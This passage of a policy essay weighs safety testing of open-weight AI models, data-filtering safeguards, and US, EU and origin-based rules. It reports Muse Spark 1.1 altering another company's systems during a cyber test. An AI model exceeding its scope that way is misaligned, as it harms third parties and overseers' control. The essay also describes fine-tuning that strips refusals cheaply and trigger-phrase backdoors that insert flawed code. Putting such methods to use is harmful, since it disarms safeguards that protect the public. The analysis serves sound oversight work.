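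Dropping the comparison with existing open-weight models would be a mistake, though, because an absolute limit can't show how much harm a government would prevent by blocking a particular release. Thinking Machines, a US company, used the comparison in July 2026 for its first open-weight model, Inkling. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company judged that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also said that staying behind the frontier was important but not sufficient.

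A rule could combine the comparison with an absolute limit that stays fixed as new models are released. The limit would stop a series of small increases from continuing indefinitely, but it would prevent much less harm once a developer anywhere had published a model that exceeds it.

### Few developers test this way

In May 2026, the US research organisation RAND published a review of developers' testing, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that existing practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open-weight ones. They proposed criteria for better evaluations and applied them to 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

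The criteria are RAND's own, so the developers weren't breaking a standard they had agreed to follow. But Casper and colleagues found a similar gap. As far as they knew in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

Later cases are more encouraging. Thinking Machines tested Inkling internally, had four outside organisations test it, and ran a fine-tuning study of its worst-case abilities. Inkling has 975 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*), so such testing is possible for very large models. The company also held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, describe how that company released GLM-5.3 in stages in August. Selected security partners evaluated the model first. Z.ai then offered wider access through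 a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Can developers build safeguards that last?

Worst-case tests would matter less if attackers couldn't easily undo safeguards. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which removing text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after training did. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

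In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They worked with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token removal as to undo a leading unlearning method. But larger models needed less retraining to undo the removal, in proportion to their original training, which suggests that the method may protect models hundreds of times bigger less well.

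In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, as a second defence, used some of those documents at regular intervals during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. To measure resistance, they counted how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as one trained on all the data.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
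|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 books. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw about 20 billion tokens. The attacker needed about 0.01% as many, compared with about 0.017% for the smallest model. The defence got stronger in absolute terms, since the attacker needed more tokens, but the attack took slightly less data relative to the amount used in training.

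In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a model and use each one to hold what the model learns about a particular subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. The developer can delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted customers.

In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it held up about as well against retraining on roughly half a million tokens. Deletion did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject, a realistic problem for a developer with trillions of tokens to sort. But they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They haven't tried the method on the largest models, or checked whether the separation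 survives the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models such as Inkling, which use only some of their parts for each token.

These defences have failed in several ways:

- **Weak filtering:** OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.
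- **Information supplied later:** A model that has never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user gives it a relevant textbook or scientific paper, as Casper and colleagues report.
- **Specialised biological models:** Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore filtered knowledge in some cases. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the results from language models carry over.

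Cybersecurity may be harder to filter out of training data than biology. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a model trained without any examples of software flaws would be bad at programming. For now, a developer who claims to have a lasting safeguard should have to show how much data, money and skill it takes to undo. An evaluator can measure that before release, and may well find that the safeguard is easy to undo.

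### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model called Alder, and a rule requires a biology test on which human specialists average 60%. All the numbers here are invented. The evaluator has $2 million to spend on modifying the model, and each score has a margin of error of five points either way. Alder passes if its score after modification is below 60% even at the top of the margin of error, and is no more than five points above the score of the best public model modified in the same way.

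| Model | As published | After modification |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8% | 52% |
| Best public model | 41% | 49% |

Alder passes because its score could be as high as 57%, which is under the limit, and it is only three points ahead of the best public model. The 8% doesn't affect the decision because it mostly reflects refusals that an attacker would remove. If the evaluator had modified Alder but not the public model, Alder would have appeared to be 11 points ahead and would have failed.

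Six months later, the developer submits a successor that scores 56% after modification. That is only four points above Alder, now the best public model, so the successor meets the second condition. But its score could be as high as 61%, so it fails the first. Tse and colleagues propose three possible outcomes for a release: full publication, restricted or staged access, and suspension. Restricted or staged access fits here. The developer could offer the successor to vetted researchers while the evaluator runs more tests, and publish the weights if a more precise result is clearly below 60%.

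Now suppose someone invents a better way to train models in biology and raises Alder itself to 63%. The evaluator made a reasonable decision on the evidence available, but Alder is now over the limit and nobody can recall it. Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open-weight models partly because developers can't correct such mistakes. If the rule had required another five points of safety margin, Alder would have failed, since 57% plus five is 62%, and its many harmless users would have gone without it. The right margin depends on how much attackers' methods will improve after a release, which researchers cannot yet predict well.

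## What happens when coverage depends on the licence or on whether weights are published?

Alder's developer had to submit it for testing because the hypothetical rule made no exception for published weights. The review that the US government set up in 2026 does exempt models with published weights, according to press accounts. The European Union's AI Act also favours open models, but it exempts them from paperwork, not from safety testing.

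### The US review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the US National Security Agency decides which models reach that level, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The order also called for a voluntary framework, described in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* by the law firm Taft. Under this framework, developers can find out whether the government considers a model covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

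The order does not make the review compulsory. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. But Ramkumar reports that industry executives have said it would be risky to skip the review, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards. MacCarthy calls the scheme voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. Developers therefore have something to gain from an exemption.

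The framework that officials showed to AI companies at the White House on 4 August exempts open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. A covered model has to stay in a high-security environment while the government reviews it, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. A separate clause says that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are public.

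### Does the exemption include Chinese models?

The first reports seemed to disagree. Ramkumar mentioned only US companies' open models, but The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese ones would not be tested either.

The two accounts probably describe the same definition. If a covered model has to be closed, the framework excludes every open-weight model, whoever made it. Ramkumar reported that closed American models would need testing, but didn't report that Chinese open-weight models would. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who described an exemption for open models in general.

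The framework would leave Chinese models out for a practical reason too, because it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese models separately.

Amazon's Ergo seems to be exempt only because its weights are public. Kimi K3 is outside the framework for that reason and also because its developer is Chinese. If the White House dropped the exemption for open-weight models, Ergo could need a review, but Kimi K3 still might not.

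### Has the exemption changed since August?

When officials presented the framework to companies, they said they might add open-weight models later, Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of US coverage, adds that an exempt model could face review if its capabilities jumped. By 13 August, the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

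There is no public confirmation that it did. In early September the non-profit Protect Democracy still described the framework as a review of models whose developers don't release their code (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the choice of models among the things the public didn't know.

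Protect Democracy had sued for the text on 1 September. The government agreed that month to a process for handling the request, then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through that list. One record is a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Another 28, the latest from 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model early. The government was evidently using the framework, but it did not say in its letter which models are covered.

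The only version of the framework on the list is older than the reports of a planned expansion. This only weakly suggests that the exemption survived, because Protect Democracy had asked for the text that officials reportedly finished by 1 August, and a later revision might fall outside the request. Open-weight models are most likely still exempt as of early December, but nobody outside the government and the companies it has briefed can check. Industry is still worried about restrictions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

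### The EU's exemption from paperwork

The EU's AI Act imposes one set of duties on all providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It imposes a second set on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by training compute. The exemption for free and open-source models removes some duties from the first set and none from the second.

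| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model that qualifies as free and open-source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
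| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. According to the Act's preamble, a model released this way is already fairly transparent, so there is less need to require documents. The copyright and data duties remain because published weights reveal little about the training data.

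Transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe, though, and the preamble says in effect that an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. It also notes that developers may find it harder to comply after an open release than before one. The EU's documentation rules therefore depend on the licence, but its safety testing rules don't. Developers must run these tests on models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, but not on ordinary models.

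The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences count. Anyone must be able to access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may require credit, but the model loses the exemption if the licence:

- allows only research or other non-commercial use
- forbids redistribution
- restricts use once a product has more than a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

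The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act. DeepSeek V4's MIT licence easily meets the conditions for the exemption. Kimi K3's licence appears to fail them because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, and Mistral Large 4's appears to fail because it reserves for Mistral the right to sell hosting. If these two models have systemic risk, the exemption wouldn't apply to them under any licence.

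In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would mainly delay and simplify rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. It would not change the open-source exemption or the testing duties for models with systemic risk.

### When publishing makes a duty impossible

California wrote its exemption to address a problem with age checks rather than AI safety testing. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and to pass an age range to apps. This suits Apple and Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central user accounts, as Slater explains. Legislators responded by exempting software that recipients may "copy, redistribute, and modify",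 and Colorado took a similar approach.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also has lighter duties for certain organisations that support such software. A volunteer and a large company could therefore have different duties under the same licence.

Each exemption makes sense for the duty it covers. A volunteer project without accounts can't collect users' ages at account setup, and a developer who has published a model's architecture has less need to describe it privately to a regulator. Neither reason applies to pre-release testing. A developer controls the weights until it publishes them, so it can test them first, and publishing them doesn't reveal how much they would help an attacker. An exemption from testing needs a separate justification, such as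 cost or the value of open models to defenders.

### A licence that bars commercial use

Suppose a developer publishes a powerful model's weights but allows only non-commercial use. Under the EU guidelines, the developer doesn't qualify for the documentation exemption. Under California's wording, a lawyer could argue either way, because recipients may copy, redistribute and modify the model, but only for non-commercial purposes.

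The US framework is harder to apply. Ramkumar describes the exempt models as ones users can download, run and customise, which would include this one. But Axios's sources describe a covered model as "closed-source", and a model can have public weights without being open source. Even DeepSeek V4 isn't open-source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Officials probably mean to exempt any model with downloadable weights, but they should state this explicitly if they expect companies to follow the rule.

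A licence's commercial terms hardly matter for safety. A ban on commercial use won't deter someone planning a cyberattack, and the weights are equally easy to modify whether or not the licence includes one. If a testing rule does exempt open-weight models, it would be more coherent to base the exemption on whether outsiders can download the weights than on the licence.

### A service first, weights later

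Many developers offer an open-weight model through their own service before they publish the weights. Kimi K3 was available this way for 11 days, and Mistral Large 4 for about three weeks. During that time the model works like a closed one, and it is unclear how the US framework would treat it.

If the rule depends on the developer's intentions, a company could promise to publish the weights, launch its service without a review and keep postponing publication. If it depends on whether the weights are public when the model first becomes available, the company would need a review for a gradual release but could avoid one by publishing everything at once. That would discourage gradual release, the more cautious approach, which let outsiders test both Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 before anyone could download them.

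A rule could close the first loophole by exempting developers only if they publish the weights within, say, 30 days, but that would pressure a developer to publish even if it found a problem during the preview. The EU avoids this for models with systemic risk because its testing duties already apply when the model is available only as a service.

### A hosted copy

Customers of an American company that hosts Kimi K3 use the model much as they would use Claude, sending requests and receiving answers without handling the weights. The reported exemption should still apply because the weights are public. A rule based on how customers use a model would instead cover Kimi K3 on the company's servers but exempt the same weights on someone's own computer.

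A company hosting Kimi K3 could fine-tune it to find software flaws and keep the new weights private. The resulting closed model may be better at hacking than anything the public can download. A sensible exemption would cover only the exact weights that the developer has published. Otherwise a company could make an open-weight model much more dangerous and claim the original's exemption for a version nobody else can inspect.

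### Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2

Meta's Muse Spark is the clearest example of a US framework that covers one version of a model but would exclude another because its weights are published. Version 1.1, which is closed, altered another company's systems during a cyber test. It had been available through Meta's service for almost four weeks when Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would put it outside the framework however capable it was.

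The exemption might not have changed much, because Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its closed models either. The government could have judged that they weren't state-of-the-art. But MacCarthy's argument for testing both versions equally doesn't depend on that. The incident happened in a test environment, where it made no difference whether Meta would publish the weights. A developer can also change its release plans at the last moment without changing the model. Under the EU's rules, Meta would have the same testing duties for both versions if both had systemic risk.

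### The case for an exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the US exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Like other critics of testing open-weight models, he objects that a test of the original weights would soon be out of date. He would rather test the systems people run, including their permissions and network access.

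Developers can answer part of this objection by testing the model after a realistic attack, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Oktenli is right that a model connected to passwords and a live network poses different risks from a file in a repository. But the government can't inspect every system that people build with downloaded weights, and criminals won't submit theirs for testing. Only tests of the original weights can inform the decision to publish them.

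Oktenli's second concern is cost. Large companies can afford months of legal work, but small American developers may not be able to, and delays could help their Chinese competitors. This is a good reason not to require expensive tests of every model on Hugging Face, but a weaker reason to exempt the most capable ones, since few small companies can build them and Amazon and Meta can handle a 30-day review. A capability threshold would protect small developers more precisely than an exemption for all open-weight models. Oktenli also writes that "Capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with exempting open-weight models regardless of their capability.

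He also points out that open weights let researchers reproduce each other's findings and let infrastructure operators keep sensitive data on their own machines. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is a good example of these benefits. But they are reasons to publish models that pass a test, and a month's delay would reduce them only slightly. They would justify an exemption only if testing stopped many worthwhile releases or kept defenders waiting much longer.

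If officials can update the classified benchmark for closed models to cover Claude, they can also use it to decide whether Ergo needs a review. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be outdated within 48 hours of getting through the process, according to 观察者网. But the benchmark has to keep up with the same technology.

### Does an exemption encourage developers to publish weights?

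The US exemption gives developers a reason to publish weights that is unrelated to the benefits of openness. A company with a model close to the government's threshold may face a month of review under tight security if it keeps the model closed, but it can release the model immediately if it publishes the weights. Open-weight releases therefore get less scrutiny, even though a company can withdraw a closed model but not published weights.

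The exemption is probably too small an incentive to change most companies' decisions about publishing weights. Anthropic, for example, earns its money by selling access to its models. Publishing the weights would let competitors sell the same access, which would cost Anthropic far more than a month's delay. The exemption matters more to a company such as Meta, which has both closed models and plans for open-weight ones, or to a company that already intends to publish weights and is deciding whether to start with a limited preview.

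There is no public evidence that any developer has published weights to avoid the review. Meta's plan for Muse Spark 1.2 isn't evidence of this, because MacCarthy doesn't link it to the exemption and Meta had published other models' weights long before the framework existed. The framework is also only four months old, and the public doesn't know which companies have submitted models. Better evidence would be a company switching from a closed to an open-weight release after officials told it its model was covered, or internal documents giving the review as a reason for publishing weights.

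The EU offers a documentation exemption for models with permissive licences, but in 2026 Moonshot AI and Mistral chose terms that appear to disqualify their largest models. They seem to have cared more about controlling hosting income than avoiding paperwork. This is weak, indirect evidence of how developers would respond to a testing exemption, because a safety review can delay a release and documentation usually doesn't. The EU exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, so if these models have it, the companies had no exemption to lose.

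An exemption can also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. A bank could reasonably choose a model that officials had tested over an equally capable one they had not. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worry more broadly that, while the framework stays secret, the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Letting open-weight developers volunteer for the review would remove the disadvantage of being exempt, but those with the most dangerous models would have the least reason to accept.

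## What happens when coverage depends on the country a model comes from?

Two weeks before the White House told AI companies that its review would exempt open-weight models, senior officials were threatening to punish the Chinese companies that make most of the best ones. The measures they discussed all depended on where a model came from, though none would have required safety tests. A testing rule could also depend on a model's country of origin.

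### The dispute over Kimi K3

Parts of the US government had wanted to restrict Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts in 2025. Officials considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. They also considered an official warning, supply-chain rules, and an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation blocked all of these proposals.

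Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Kratsios also claimed that the company had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

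Moonshot AI denied distilling other models and published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, as planned. The same day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

The public evidence against Moonshot AI is thin. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence as a teacher model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI has commercial reasons to believe the accusation. In September, three US security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's awareness.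 The agencies' accusation carries more weight than a social media post, but it doesn't establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude.

Whether Moonshot AI copied Claude hardly matters for a safety test, because a model that can write exploits is equally dangerous whether it learned from Claude or from scratch. If Moonshot did copy Claude, Anthropic could pursue a legal claim. Just Security suggests going to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing imports out of the country, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Commission's power doesn't extend to electronic transmissions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, although terms of service bind only those who agreed to them.

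### What the US government adopted

| Measure discussed | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers to restrict dealings in Chinese models | Not used |
| Sanctions or Entity List designations for distillation | Threatened in July, not imposed |
| Export controls on US companies' use of Chinese models | Not adopted |
| Ban on use by federal agencies | In proposed bills, not law by mid-October |
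| Official warnings | Joint advisory on distillation, 8 September |
| Disclosure by US companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

By 20 November officials had issued a warning but had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the dispute, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the government issued rules that month against remote access to advanced US chips. Those rules could make it harder for Chinese developers to train their next models, but they don't affect who may use the existing ones.

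An Entity List designation might achieve less than its supporters expect. Axios' sources said it would effectively cut off American access, but Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July. Hugging Face needed only a copy of the weights and supplied nothing to Z.ai.

### Which problems could a test find?

One better argument for origin-based rules than distillation is that the Chinese government has influence over the country's developers, which can affect their models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, cites CAISI's finding that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions in several languages, and that each new model does so more than the last. They do this even when run on American servers.

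An evaluator can detect such a slant by asking every model the same questions about Tiananmen Square or China's territorial claims. Knowing a model's origin helps the evaluator choose questions, but the evaluator doesn't have to test only Chinese models. Political slant is also a different problem from cyberattacks, pathogens or loss of control, so a safety rule might leave it out.

Insecure code is closer to what safety tests usually cover. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20 programs in 100 normally had such a flaw, up to 30 would have one after a sensitive prompt. An ordinary coding test would miss this because its prompts wouldn't normally mention politics. Now that researchers know about the effect, they can check any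 model for it by giving it the same tasks with and without the sensitive words.

Weak safeguards are even easier to measure, and they vary among Chinese developers. One DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Z.ai's newest model originally refused about 95% of requests in one assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of a congressional investigation, reports that spending an estimated $4,400 reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. OpenAI also removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, so American models can lose their safeguards too.

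Deliberately hidden behaviour is the hardest case. A developer could train a model to write secure code until it sees a particular phrase, and then to insert a flaw. A test can find such a backdoor if the evaluator happens to trigger it or recognises traces of it in the weights, but passing the test doesn't show that there is none. If the trigger were a string of ten lower-case letters and digits, there would be about 3.7 quadrillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than a century. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* is therefore too optimistic in listing such backdoors among the things evaluators can measure.

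When a test can't show whether a model has a backdoor, it is reasonable to consider who trained the model and who could have pressured them. A hostile government has a motive and the means to plant a backdoor. But the article cites no case of one being found in a Chinese model, and an employee or intruder could plant one at an American company.

A test also can't reveal what a government may order a developer to do next year. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it performed, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to its users' systems. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot running on servers in China, where the developer can read requests and change the model. It applies much less to downloaded weights, which Moonshot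 AI can neither monitor nor alter, because the user takes on a new risk only by installing a new version.

A developer abroad could also hide a failed test or ignore a court order more easily than an American one could. But evaluators can examine published weights without the developer's help. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee are also worried about dependence on Chinese models. Their chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They point to licence terms like Kimi K3's, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. No safety test can measure this dependence. But the danger is limited, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the supply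 of new ones stops.

An origin-based testing rule therefore adds little. If a test can find a problem, the government can run it on every sufficiently capable model, and testing only Chinese models doesn't help with problems that no test can find. I think it would make more sense to bar distrusted developers' models from systems where a hidden fault could do great harm, although this wouldn't stop criminals from using the models. The House chairmen recommend such a bar for federal systems and contract work, and for high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

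### Is safety a cover for protectionism?

The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in an independent ranking that the House committees reviewed. A rule against Chinese models would therefore remove much of American developers' competition, whatever the rule's purpose. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also from Just Security, argues that treating Chinese open-weight models as too risky and American ones as safe would make safety a "smokescreen for protectionism".

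Critics suspect Amodei's company, Anthropic, of this motive, but he accepts part of the objection. In Anthropic's July statement he wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition but wouldn't prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear about China is that its government will use powerful AI for military superiority or repression, and he wants to restrict chip sales to prevent this. If that is the main danger, the most dangerous model might be one that nobody outside the Chinese state can download. Mishcon de Reya comments that worrying about capability in "the wrong state's hands" may be correct as US policy but "is not a safety argument".

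*Test, Standardize, Restrict* answers the charge of protectionism by proposing that the US test models jointly with its allies, publish the results and apply the same standards to American and foreign models, open and closed. Any model that met the standards would count as safe. The article also predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting them and calls for direct action to weaken China's AI developers. The prediction may be right, but a government that announced it before setting the standards would struggle to persuade anyone that the test was fair.

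A danger can be real whatever the motives of the people who support a rule against it. A better check on the rule is whether it would let a Chinese model that passed the tests enter the market and stop an American model that failed them. Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time.

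### An American product with a Chinese base

Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the use of Moonshot's model became public only after an independent developer identified it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If Anysphere also arranged for a company in Germany to host Composer 2 for European customers, the definition of "origin" would determine whether a rule for Chinese models covered it.

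| Definition of origin | Composer 2's origin | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the final model's developer | United States | No |
| Place of training | Wherever the computers were, possibly several countries | Unclear |
| Base model | China | Yes |

A developer's headquarters are easy to check, but a rule based on them is also easy to evade. An American company could fine-tune a Chinese model slightly and publish the result as an American one, even though a backdoor in the original might survive the fine-tuning. A Chinese developer could also move its headquarters to Singapore.

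Defining a model's country by where it was trained can produce odd results. Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI used advanced chips in Thailand as well as chips it obtained directly. If it trained Kimi K3 on the chips in Thailand, Kimi K3 would count as a Thai model, and Moonshot AI would avoid a rule for Chinese models by renting computers abroad. The location of the computers matters for chip controls, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do or who influenced its behaviour.

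If the concern is hidden behaviour, the base model is the best guide, because a derivative model inherits most of what its base learned. But Anysphere's customers could not easily find out which base model the company had used. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, to help buyers trace the base model.

A rule based on the base model also has to specify how much of the original must remain. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or models "substantially derived" from theirs. A model could be derived from another through fine-tuning, merging, storing the weights less precisely, or distillation. An American model trained from scratch on answers from Alibaba's Qwen could then count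 as Chinese. By the same reasoning, Kimi K3 would count as partly American if Kratsios is right about distillation.

Hosting Composer 2 in Germany doesn't change any of these answers unless the rule also depends on where the service runs or who operates it. An evaluator who tested Composer 2 itself for dangerous abilities could ignore the models it was built from and get the same result under all three definitions.

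### Effects on developers and their customers

A testing rule that covered only Chinese models would spare American open-weight developers, such as Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI, the cost of testing. A ban on Chinese models would help them more, by removing cheaper rivals from their home market. But they would still face those rivals abroad, and under the testing rule they would have no official result to show a cautious foreign buyer. American developers who build on Chinese models could lose access to them or have their own models counted as Chinese. Researchers would also have fewer capable models to study.

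Companies that already use Chinese models have more to lose. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most others almost immediately. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. If DoorDash had to pay $100,000 to test each family (an invented price), it would spend $2.5 million on testing, while the running costs could be as low as $125,000. Having one evaluator test each original model and publish the result would be far cheaper for everyone.

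The China FIREWALL Act, a bill two House members introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from buying software built on Chinese models, so an American supplier could lose government customers even if its product had passed every safety test. A milder plan under discussion in November would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Customers wouldn't learn from these statements whether a model was safe or how much the company had changed it. Thomson Reuters, which also uses Qwen, says it "substantially retrained" its version for safety, accuracy and neutrality.

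Chinese developers might lose less money than these measures suggest. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid these developers nothing. Moonshot AI could lose hosting agreements with large American cloud companies, but its weights would remain available elsewhere. Access to the American market gives Moonshot AI a reason to invest in better safeguards only if its models can qualify by passing a safety test, even though they are Chinese.

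### China's own filing requirement

China already screens AI services before the public can use them. According to *Regulate, Don't Ban*, both Chinese and foreign developers must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and show that it satisfies the state's strict content controls. The article argues that China could hardly object if the United States also required developers to pass a test before entering its market.

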